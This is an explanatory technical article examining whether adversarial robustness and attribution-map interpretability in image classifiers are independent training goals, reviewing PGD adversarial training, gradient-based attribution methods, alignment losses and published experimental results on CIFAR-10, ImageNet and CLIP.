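# Are interpretability and adversarial robustness independent goals in neural network training?

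## The two objectives and what it means to call them orthogonal

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Developers judge it first by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they often also want adversarial robustness and interpretability. A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps its answer when somebody slightly alters the image to change that answer. Interpretability is a broad term, but in this field it usually means that a person can see which parts of the image drove the decision and finds those parts relevant.

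According to *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), researchers at first assumed that vulnerability to attack and opaqueness were unrelated problems. Several experiments, most of them qualitative, then suggested that robust networks also tend to be interpretable. Calling the two goals "orthogonal" means that they are independent, so each needs its own training. If they are linked instead, training for one may also improve or worsen the other.

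Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. A developer can pursue either interpretability or adversarial robustness by changing that loss.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, usually all those of size at most ε in a given norm (a way of measuring length). Under an L∞ limit, each pixel value may change by at most ε. Under an L2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many.

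A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by about 0.03. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009. Both limits are substitutes for an ideal threat model. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that the ideal model would contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same, but that nobody can define that set rigorously.

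Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why such small changes work. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. Each input moves only slightly, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and images can have thousands. The same reasoning holds approximately for a deep network, with the weights replaced by the input gradient, which is the derivative of the model's loss or score with respect to each input value. The resulting one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds ε · sign(∇ₓL) to the image x, where L is the loss. With ε at 0.25, it made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

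Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step in smaller strides. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it for an L∞ limit, it runs like this:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
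4. Project the result back inside the limit, by clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is a min-max problem, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image:

min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

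The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attack's output. For each batch of images, the training program holds the weights fixed while it runs PGD, then updates them on the perturbed images. This might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst case changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

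On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on unmodified images could classify 95.2% of clean images correctly. The network trained with their method in 2017, with ε at 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, classified 87.3% correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the threat model.

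### Three ways to compute an attribution map

An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest is the input gradient, which here means the gradient of the class score, not the loss. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies it with a first-order Taylor expansion. Close to a given image, the class score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. The paper's map uses the largest absolute value across the colour channels, so it shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel but not whether making the pixel lighter or darker would raise the score.

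The gradient can miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

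IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. More generally, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Several sets of axioms single out the method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof of this fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

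Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids Aₖ that each respond to some visual feature. It averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z positions of each grid to get a weight for that grid, then adds the grids up with those weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

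The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. The map is also coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used, so it can show that the model relied on the dog rather than the sofa, but not which way any pixel would have to change.

### Training the map itself

All three maps are differentiable, which means that a developer can train on them. An alignment loss is a training term that penalises disagreement between the model's attribution map and a reference. In the general form, A(x) is the map, M(x) the reference, d a distance and λ a weight:

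L_total = L_class + λ · d(A(x), M(x))

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used an early version, in which annotators marked irrelevant pixels and the loss penalised the squared input gradient there. The paper recommends choosing λ so that the two terms have similar magnitudes, which meant 1,000 in most of its experiments. In one experiment, a model could classify tiny images by either of two rules that fit the labels equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Ordinary training always found the corner rule. Adding an alignment loss that penalised gradients at the corners made the model learn the top-row rule instead.

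The definition of agreement varies a good deal between methods. Location alignment requires only that the attribution fall on the right region. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) draws a box around the object and maximises the share of positive attribution inside it. If 60 of 100 units of positive attribution fall inside the box around a dog, the score is 0.6, however those 60 units are distributed within it.

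Direction alignment makes the input gradient point in the same direction as a reference vector, signs included. Ganz and colleagues penalise one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose an image has two pixels and the reference is (1, −1), meaning "lighten the first, darken the second". A gradient of (2, −2) incurs no penalty, while (2, 2) incurs a penalty of 1. The two gradients have the same absolute values, so a map of the kind Simonyan and colleagues drew would look identical for both. A gradient of (0.02, −0.02) also incurs no penalty, because the cosine does not depend on the gradient's norm, or overall size.

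Attribution stability means that the map changes little when the input is slightly perturbed, so it can be measured without an outside reference. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) trains for it with a penalty built on integrated gradients. A model whose map always falls on the grass beside the dog is perfectly stable but badly aligned. Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian found this mismatch in practice in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, where they attacked the maps of several models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The most important pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 72% in a model trained for stability and by 46% in an adversarially trained one. But all ten people in their user study judged that the stability-trained model's maps missed the object, whereas the adversarially trained model's maps followed it in the paper's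 examples. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that stability can also arise from the dynamics of standard training, so it may not need a dedicated loss.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Two objectives are orthogonal, in the sense that matters most to a developer, if training for one leaves the measure of the other unchanged. Geometrically, they are orthogonal if their losses have perpendicular gradients in weight space, so that a very small gradient step that lowers one loss does not, to a first approximation, change the other. Statistically, they are orthogonal if their scores are uncorrelated across existing models.

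These can easily differ. For example, an invented model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its alignment loss is A = (1 − u)², so training on A alone moves u to 1 and leaves v at 0. The table pairs each of three possible robustness losses R, all equal to 1 at the start, with a different population of existing models.

| Robustness loss R | R after training on A alone | Gradients of A and R at the start | Existing models (u, v), in equal numbers | A and R across those models |
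|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + u(1 − u) − v)² | 1, unchanged | Not perpendicular | (0, 0), (1, 1) | Correlated |
| (1 + u² − v)² | 4, worse | Perpendicular | (0, 0), (1, 2) | Correlated |
| (1 + u − v)² | 4, worse | Not perpendicular | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) | Uncorrelated |

Each row satisfies exactly one of the three senses. In the top row, R rises as u moves toward 1, then returns to its old value when u gets there. The independence also holds in only one direction, since training on R alone pushes u below zero and makes A worse. In the middle row, the right angle exists at the starting point and disappears as soon as u moves. In the bottom row, the developers who raised u also happened to raise v, which hid the damage. In real networks, with millions of weights, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a near-right angle is weak evidence of anything.

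*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) gives an example of the statistical sense, though it uses "alignment" to mean similarity to biological vision. Across 118 existing models, average similarity to recordings from the visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, although some individual benchmarks, notably those on texture and shape, predicted it well. Because the models also differed in architecture and training method, a correlation across them, weak or strong, does not show what effect adding an alignment loss to a particular model would have.

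### The two-by-two test

To find that out, a researcher can train the same network four times: with neither loss, with the alignment loss alone, with adversarial training alone, and with both. The difference between "alignment only" and "neither" is the effect of alignment on an ordinary model. The difference between "both" and "adversarial only" is its effect on an adversarially trained model. The main effect of alignment is the average of these two differences. The interaction is the second difference minus the first, and it measures how much adversarial training changes the effect of alignment. Swapping the two losses in these calculations gives the main effect of adversarial training. The robust accuracies below are invented percentages.

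| Pattern | Neither | Alignment only | Adversarial only | Both | Main effect of alignment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial substitutes | 5 | 25 | 45 | 47 | +11 | −18 |
| Useful only together | 5 | 5 | 45 | 51 | +3 | +6 |
| Opposite effects | 5 | 11 | 45 | 39 | 0 | −12 |

Independence requires both the main effect and the interaction to be close to zero. In the bottom row, the main effect is zero but the interaction is not, because alignment adds six points to one model and takes six from the other.

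Ordinary networks often have almost no robust accuracy. Gali and colleagues measured 0.01% on Fashion-MNIST for a network with 91% clean accuracy. If alignment alone also yields roughly zero, the attack may be too strong to reveal a small gain, and the researcher should repeat the test at a smaller ε. The four runs should use the same optimiser settings, because ordinary training dynamics can themselves affect attributions, and the researcher should repeat each one from several random starts to separate an effect from noise. The choice of attack and of interpretability score can also change the result.

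Clean accuracy and attribution scores should also be measured for the same four models. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) recommends this kind of check for every technique that improves one desirable property of a model, after finding documented cases where improving either robustness or explainability harmed the other.

Researchers hold four views about what such a test would find. The first is that robust training makes attributions easier to read, so adversarial training alone should raise the attribution score. Ganz and colleagues argue the converse, that a classifier becomes more robust when its gradients are perceptually aligned, meaning that changing an image along them makes it look more like the target class. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) represents a third view, that training a model to keep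 its attribution map stable under perturbation also protects its predictions. The fourth view, which draws on published two-by-two experiments, is that alignment leaves robustness unchanged and that robust accuracy depends only on adversarial training.

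## The view that robust training makes attributions easier to read

Researchers noticed that robust networks tend to have more readable attribution maps before they could explain why.

### The early observations

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, started from the fact that the input gradient is both a simple explanation and the raw material of many attacks. A noisy gradient may mean that the model really is sensitive to background pixels, in which case methods that smooth the picture hide a fault in the model. Their remedy adds the squared size of the loss gradient to the training loss:

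L_total = L_class + λ · ‖∇ₓL_class‖²

This penalty only discourages small changes to the input from having a large effect on the loss. It is not an alignment loss, because it has no reference. Small networks trained this way on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, resisted one-step adversarial examples made to fool other models, but examples made for these networks still fooled them.

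The paper also includes a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 images of digits that an attack had altered until a model gave a chosen wrong answer, and named the digits that each image most plausibly showed. On MNIST, participants ranked the attacker's target digit first for 16.4% of the images that fooled the regularised model, against 2.0% for the ordinary model. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Participants also found more of the regularised model's mistakes reasonable (41.8% against 26.0% on MNIST, 81.5% against 63.3% on SVHN). But the p-values for these differences were 0.07 and 0.08, and the count of "reasonable" mistakes included images in which the person saw no plausible digit at all.

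The study tested whether people could make sense of the altered images, not the attribution maps. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the maps by eye and found that the regularised models' gradients were clearly smoother, while adversarial training with a one-step attack helped only slightly.

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained with the stronger, multi-step attack had gradients that reproduced structures from the input image. According to Etmann, Lunz and colleagues in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness and could not explain it.

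### The linear case

Etmann and colleagues looked for the explanation in the simplest possible model. A linear classifier without a bias term multiplies each pixel value in x by a weight in z, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the sum, ⟨x, z⟩. Its input gradient is z. Its robustness ρ(x) at an image x is the L2 length of the smallest change that flips the answer, or in other words the distance to the decision boundary. The derivation is short:

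1. To flip the sign, a change e must shift the sum by at least |⟨x, z⟩|.
2. A change of length ‖e‖ can shift the sum by at most ‖e‖ · ‖z‖, and it does so when it lies along z.
3. The smallest sufficient length is therefore ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖.

The right-hand side also measures how closely the gradient resembles the image. It equals ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the two, and Etmann and colleagues call it the alignment. For a two-pixel image x = (3, 4) and a gradient of (1, 0), the alignment and the distance to the boundary are both 3. If the gradient is instead (3, 4), which points the same way as the image, both are 5, the largest value possible for this image.

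The equality no longer holds with a bias term b, because the distance becomes |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖. If z = (4, −3) and b = 10, the gradient is perpendicular to the same image, so the alignment is 0, but the distance to the boundary is 2. A linear classifier also has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient cannot resemble each of them.

Alignment in this sense compares the gradient with the image and involves no human judgement. For photographs, it probably agrees with human judgement, since people tend to approve of a map in which they can see the object. The two can disagree on MNIST, where the black background has the value zero. A model may correctly rely on the absence of a stroke there, but that part of its gradient adds nothing to ⟨x, z⟩.

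### Where the linear result weakens

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units and are linear within small regions of the input space. Etmann and colleagues proved that such a network keeps the equality if it has no bias terms, provided that one estimates the distance to the boundary from the local gradient and uses the gradient g of the gap between the top score and its closest rival. With bias terms, only an inequality remains:

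estimated robustness ≤ alignment + |β| / ‖g‖

Here β is the part of the score gap that comes from the biases. A robust network must therefore have either a large alignment or a large bias term.

To see which, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with increasing amounts of the kind of gradient penalty Ross and Doshi-Velez used. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off about where the bias terms started to matter.

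The results for individual images were less favourable. Within a single MNIST model, images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary, but the paper found no visible correlation within a single ImageNet model. The product of image and gradient was also centred near zero on ImageNet, so about half of the gradients pointed away from the image, and the rising median reflected a wider spread in both directions. A robust ImageNet model therefore has better-aligned gradients overall, but a user cannot tell from one image's map how easy that image is to attack.

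Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes ImageNet networks behave more like the linear model. The alignment made up less than 0.55 of the right-hand side of the inequality in the least robust network and almost 0.85 in the most robust.

### Robustness without adversarial training

None of those networks was trained on adversarial examples, so the effect does not depend on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) add a second case in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. This guarantees that the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of the original image that the user can compute.

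Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network and then used PGD to raise the score of a chosen class, with a limit large enough to redraw the image. On an ordinary network, this turned the image into grain, but on the smoothed network it produced recognisable features of the chosen class, much as it did on an adversarially trained network. With more noise, which makes the smoothed network more robust but less accurate, PGD tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts. The only evidence is pictures, and some of them lack overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

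Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the gradient of a smoothed network is the same as SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of the image. Some of the improvement that Kaur and colleagues saw may therefore come directly from the averaging.

### Why robust gradients might look like images

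Among all possible arrangements of pixel values, recognisable images occupy a thin region called the image manifold. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, proposed that adversarial training keeps the gradient close to this region. They trained a generative network to reconstruct images and measured how far adversarial examples lay from their reconstructions. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, examples made against adversarially trained networks lay closer to their reconstructions than examples made against ordinary networks, and training against a stronger attack brought them closer still.

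Kim and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training can leave the decision boundary tilted along directions in which the data barely vary. The shortest way across such a boundary leaves the data manifold, so the adversarial change looks like noise. They suggest that adversarial training removes the tilt, so the shortest way across leads towards real examples of the other class. They observed this in a two-dimensional toy dataset.

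Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed the idea into a theory of off-manifold robustness. It has five steps:

1. Any small change to an image has a part along the manifold, which leads to another plausible image, and a part perpendicular to it. The gradient divides in the same way.
2. For very small random noise u, the model's output changes by about ∇f · u. The average squared change is therefore proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only off-manifold, it is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part.
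3. It follows that the off-manifold share of the model's sensitivity equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 perpendicular to it, both shares are 1/10. A model that ignores off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies along the manifold, and the reverse also holds.
4. The best possible classifier, which knows the true probability of every class, has gradients only on the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, its gradient on the background is zero.
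5. Robust training moves ordinary networks in this direction. A penalty on the gradient applies equally to both parts, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. It can give up off-manifold sensitivity at no cost to accuracy, so that tends to go first.

The third and fourth steps are theorems. The paper supports the fifth with experiments but does not prove it. The idea that people find a gradient readable when it falls on the informative parts is a hypothesis.

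Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths. Their reference for a good gradient came from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate how to change a picture to make it more probable. They compared the classifier's gradient with this reference using a standard measure of perceptual similarity. Three regimes appeared as training put more weight on robustness.

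| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Similarity of the gradient to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | About the same | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Declining |

The names come from the paper, where "Bayes" refers to the best possible classifier in the fourth step. The pattern was similar across the training methods, and the decline at the far end also appeared on a version of ImageNet with small images. A separate test added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distraction unrelated to the digit. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was larger than in the ordinary network.

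If this account is right, some robustness makes gradients more readable, but training for robustness past the middle regime reduces both readability and accuracy. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because the diffusion model is only a substitute for the best possible classifier.

Wang and colleagues explain the same observation through the shape of the decision boundary. Robust networks have smoother boundaries, so the gradient at an image is close to the gradient at the nearest boundary point, which shows what would have to change for the answer to change. On ImageNet, the distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained against L2 attacks. Unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the gradients were not scaled to unit length, and some of the fall may only reflect smaller gradients in the robust network. Closer agreement between the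 two gradients was also inconsistently related to how well the maps located the object, with correlations ranging from −0.19 to 0.46 across four scores. This account fits the one by Kim and colleagues fairly well, since removing a tilt also changes which way the nearest boundary faces.

### Sparse maps and the choice of threat model

Robust networks' attribution maps can also be sparse, with a few pixels receiving most of the attribution, but this depends largely on the threat model. By the reasoning behind the fast gradient sign method, a small attack under an L∞ limit of ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. Under an L2 limit of ε, the increase is about ε times the gradient's ordinary length. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42. Training against L∞ attacks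 therefore favours the first gradient, which is nonzero at only one pixel, while training against L2 attacks favours neither.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with a single hidden layer. The proof lets the amount of data and the network's width grow while ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. Training then selects, from the classifiers with the best possible accuracy, one that minimises a combination of its complexity and the average sum of absolute gradient values. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, but it covers the original method only in special cases.

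Experiments on much deeper networks gave the same result. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained against stronger L∞ attacks had sparser gradients. Training against L2 attacks did not increase Hoyer sparsity, which measures how unevenly the attribution is distributed, regardless of its total size. Kim and colleagues had earlier observed by eye that gradients from L∞ training looked sparse but broken up, while those from L2 training looked smooth and less sparse. Sparsity therefore comes from one particular kind of robust training, and a sparse map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

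### Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained to recognize a fixed list of classes. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, extended it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class. They trained CLIP's image encoder for two more passes through ImageNet, without labels or captions, to produce nearly the same internal representation for a perturbed image as the original encoder produced for the clean one.

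Gong and colleagues then tested the maps on 12,419 ImageNet images in which annotators had outlined the object. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. The energy score is the share of the map's total score that falls on the object. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on top of the encoder for a new task.

| Attribution map and task | Pointing game before | Pointing game after | Energy score before | Energy score after |
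|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, matching with text | 25.8% | 71.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
| Grad-CAM, matching with text | 51.0% | 74.0% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| Grad-ECLIP (designed for CLIP), matching with text | 86.6% | 87.4% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Input gradient, linear probe | 27.8% | 65.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Grad-CAM, linear probe | 33.3% | 33.6% | 36.3% | 37.0% |

Robust training made the raw gradient far better at locating objects, but it hardly changed the results for Grad-ECLIP, which already located them well, or for Grad-CAM on the linear probe. A developer who already uses a strong attribution method may therefore gain little from robust training. The scores also measure only location, so they cannot show whether the gradients point in a sensible direction.

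Gong and colleagues also departed from ordinary adversarial training. They chose a penalty on the perturbation that is mathematically equivalent to a sparsity penalty on the gradient, and they averaged over random noise. The experiment therefore shows what robust training can do when researchers design it to produce readable maps.

Fine-tuning did make the model more robust. In a larger version of CLIP, fine-tuning with ε at 4/255 raised ImageNet accuracy under attacks of size 2/255 from 0% to 53.7%.

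### What the improvement costs

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. In the larger CLIP model, the same fine-tuning lowered it from 74.9% to 70.9% on ImageNet and from 73.0% to 61.0% on average across other datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.7% to 18.6%.

Kim and colleagues studied this trade-off on CIFAR-10. To score a gradient map, they deleted the pixels it ranked as most important, retrained a network on the damaged images and measured how much accuracy dropped. A larger drop means the map had found pixels that matter. They also ran the reverse test, deleting the least important pixels, where a smaller drop is better. With each increase in the strength of the attack used in training, clean accuracy fell and the maps scored better, except for the plain gradient of L2-trained networks in the reverse test. Their ordinary network reached only 73.6%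 accuracy, so the exact size of the trade-off may not carry over to better models.

Later results suggest that the initial gains in readability require little loss of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues found that networks trained with a small ε had sparser gradients than ordinary networks at comparable accuracy. CLIP fine-tuned with ε at 1/255 scored 75.9% on clean ImageNet images, slightly above the original, though its average on the other datasets fell by almost three points. Both results fit the middle regime that Srinivas and colleagues describe.

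Adversarial training may also make attributions less stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the input. But it worsened a stability score, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the model's outputs. Lower is better, and on CIFAR-10 the score rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Adversarial training also makes the outputs change less, which could raise this ratio even if the maps were no less stable. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal features reversed some of the increase.

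The same paper has the most direct evidence on human readers. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had produced them. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Average ratings of trust rose from 2.02 to 3.08. With the blurring layer, the averages were 3.33 for information and 3.14 for trust. Some participants described the adversarially trained networks' maps as "sharper but incomplete". The study collected opinions about the maps and did not test whether they helped the students predict the model's behaviour.

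### Data other than images

All of these experiments use pictures, and there is reason to doubt that the effect would carry over to other data. People barely notice small changes to pixel values, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like a human viewer in at least one respect. Blood test results have no similar link to human perception. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from a weighted sum of fifty measurements, and the sums for healthy and ill patients are so far apart that no permitted change to the measurements can move a patient across the threshold between them. The sum is then a robust feature, but a doctor may be unable to interpret it.

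The sparsity result might hold better for data other than images, because the mathematics does not require the inputs to be pixels. Training against L∞ attacks could make a model rely on fewer measurements, though a doctor might not find those measurements meaningful.

The theory of off-manifold robustness has a related limit even for pictures. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the images in some datasets have no uninformative parts. If a dataset mixes everyday photographs with images of deep space, the background helps to identify the class. Even the best possible classifier would then have gradients across the whole picture, and its map would not highlight any particular region.

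### Why the reverse does not follow

There is strong evidence that robust training improves gradient maps for images, at least for the raw gradient. This evidence does not show whether an alignment loss would make a network more robust. In the two-by-two test, these studies compare "adversarial only" with "neither". Measuring the effect of alignment requires the other two runs, which train the map directly.

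Robust training changes several things at once, including the direction of the gradient, its size and the smoothness of the decision boundary. A readable attribution map may be a by-product of the change that protects the network. Wang and colleagues obtained sharper maps, better focused on the object, from ordinary networks by computing attributions from the nearest decision boundary instead of from the image alone. They did not retrain the networks, which remained exactly as easy to attack as before.

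Two of the mathematical results hold in both directions, but neither shows that readable attributions generally make a model robust. The equivalence that Srinivas and colleagues proved concerns the share of a model's sensitivity that is off-manifold. A model can have a gradient that lies perfectly along the manifold and still change its answer after a small step in that direction. The linear equality implies that raising the alignment raises the distance to the boundary, but only if the model has no bias term and "alignment" means resemblance to the input image, not to a person's reference map.

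Etmann and colleagues considered training for this kind of alignment, with the following penalty, where Ψ is the class score:

λ · (‖x‖² · ‖∇Ψ‖² − ⟨x, ∇Ψ⟩²)

The penalty is zero when the gradient is parallel to the image, but it also becomes smaller whenever the gradient shrinks, whatever its direction. They warned that any robustness gained this way might come from the smaller gradient rather than better alignment.

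## The view that aligned gradients make a classifier robust

Ganz and colleagues tested whether alignment protects a network by using a loss that depends only on the gradient's direction, unlike the penalty Etmann and colleagues considered. They expected a classifier with perceptually aligned gradients to be robust, by analogy with human vision. A person who knows how a cat differs from a dog can describe how to redraw one as the other, and changes unrelated to that difference do not affect which animal the person identifies.

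Testing this required a network that had such gradients but had never undergone robust training.

### A loss on the gradient's direction

The training loss has one alignment term for every class:

L_total = L_class + λ · Σₖ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₖ(x), g(x, k))]

Here fₖ is the score for class k, and g(x, k) is a target gradient, a direction in which changing the image x should make it look more like class k. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each training image has ten targets. For a photograph of a dog, one target points towards "horse" and another towards "lorry". The network trains only on ordinary images, without attacks or added noise. The loss does not directly reward a smaller gradient, though training could still produce one.

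Ganz and colleagues then ran the same kind of large-limit PGD test as Kaur and colleagues, and judged the pictures by eye because perceptual alignment has no accepted numerical measure. After that, they measured robust accuracy.

### Four sources of target gradients

Nobody knows the correct target for a given image and class, so the experiments compare four approximations. Three of them choose a representative image rₖ for each class and point from the current image towards it, so that g(x, k) = rₖ − x:

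- One image: rₖ is an arbitrary training image of class k, the same for every x.
- Class mean: rₖ is the average of all training images of class k.
- Nearest neighbour: rₖ is the image closest to x, in L2 distance, among a limited sample from class k.

The fourth source is a diffusion model, which Srinivas and colleagues also used as a reference. Such a model estimates the score, which is the gradient of log p(x). If the model also takes a class label, it can estimate the gradient of log p(x | k), which points towards more probable pictures of class k. Bayes' rule connects these two quantities with the one a classifier estimates:

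p(k | x) = p(x | k) · p(k) / p(x)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The term p(k) does not depend on the image, so it vanishes from the gradient:

∇ₓ log p(k | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | k) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

Suppose a picture has two pixels, the score for "horse" is (3, 1), and the score without a label is (1, 1). Subtracting the second score from the first gives (2, 0). Raising the second pixel would make the picture more realistic whatever it showed, so that change cancels out, leaving only the change specific to horses.

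A diffusion model works on noisy images, whereas the classifier sees clean ones, so Ganz and colleagues assume that a moderate amount of noise barely changes the class probabilities. They chose a moderate level because the two scores are almost identical when there is very little noise, so their difference has no recognisable content, and when there is a lot of noise the difference has little to do with the original image. The resulting targets concentrate on the object, while the three simpler kinds show a faint overlay of two photographs.

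### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Ganz and colleagues measured its robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. One of these attacks does not use gradients, which is important because a loss on the gradients might make them useless to an attacker without making the classifier robust. The attacks could change each input by at most 0.5 in L2 norm or 8/255 in L∞ norm.

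| Training | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 | Robust accuracy, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned to one image | 0.2 | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class mean | 0.2 | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbour | 0.2 | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to diffusion scores | 1.5 | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | – | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
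| Adversarial, L∞ | – | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

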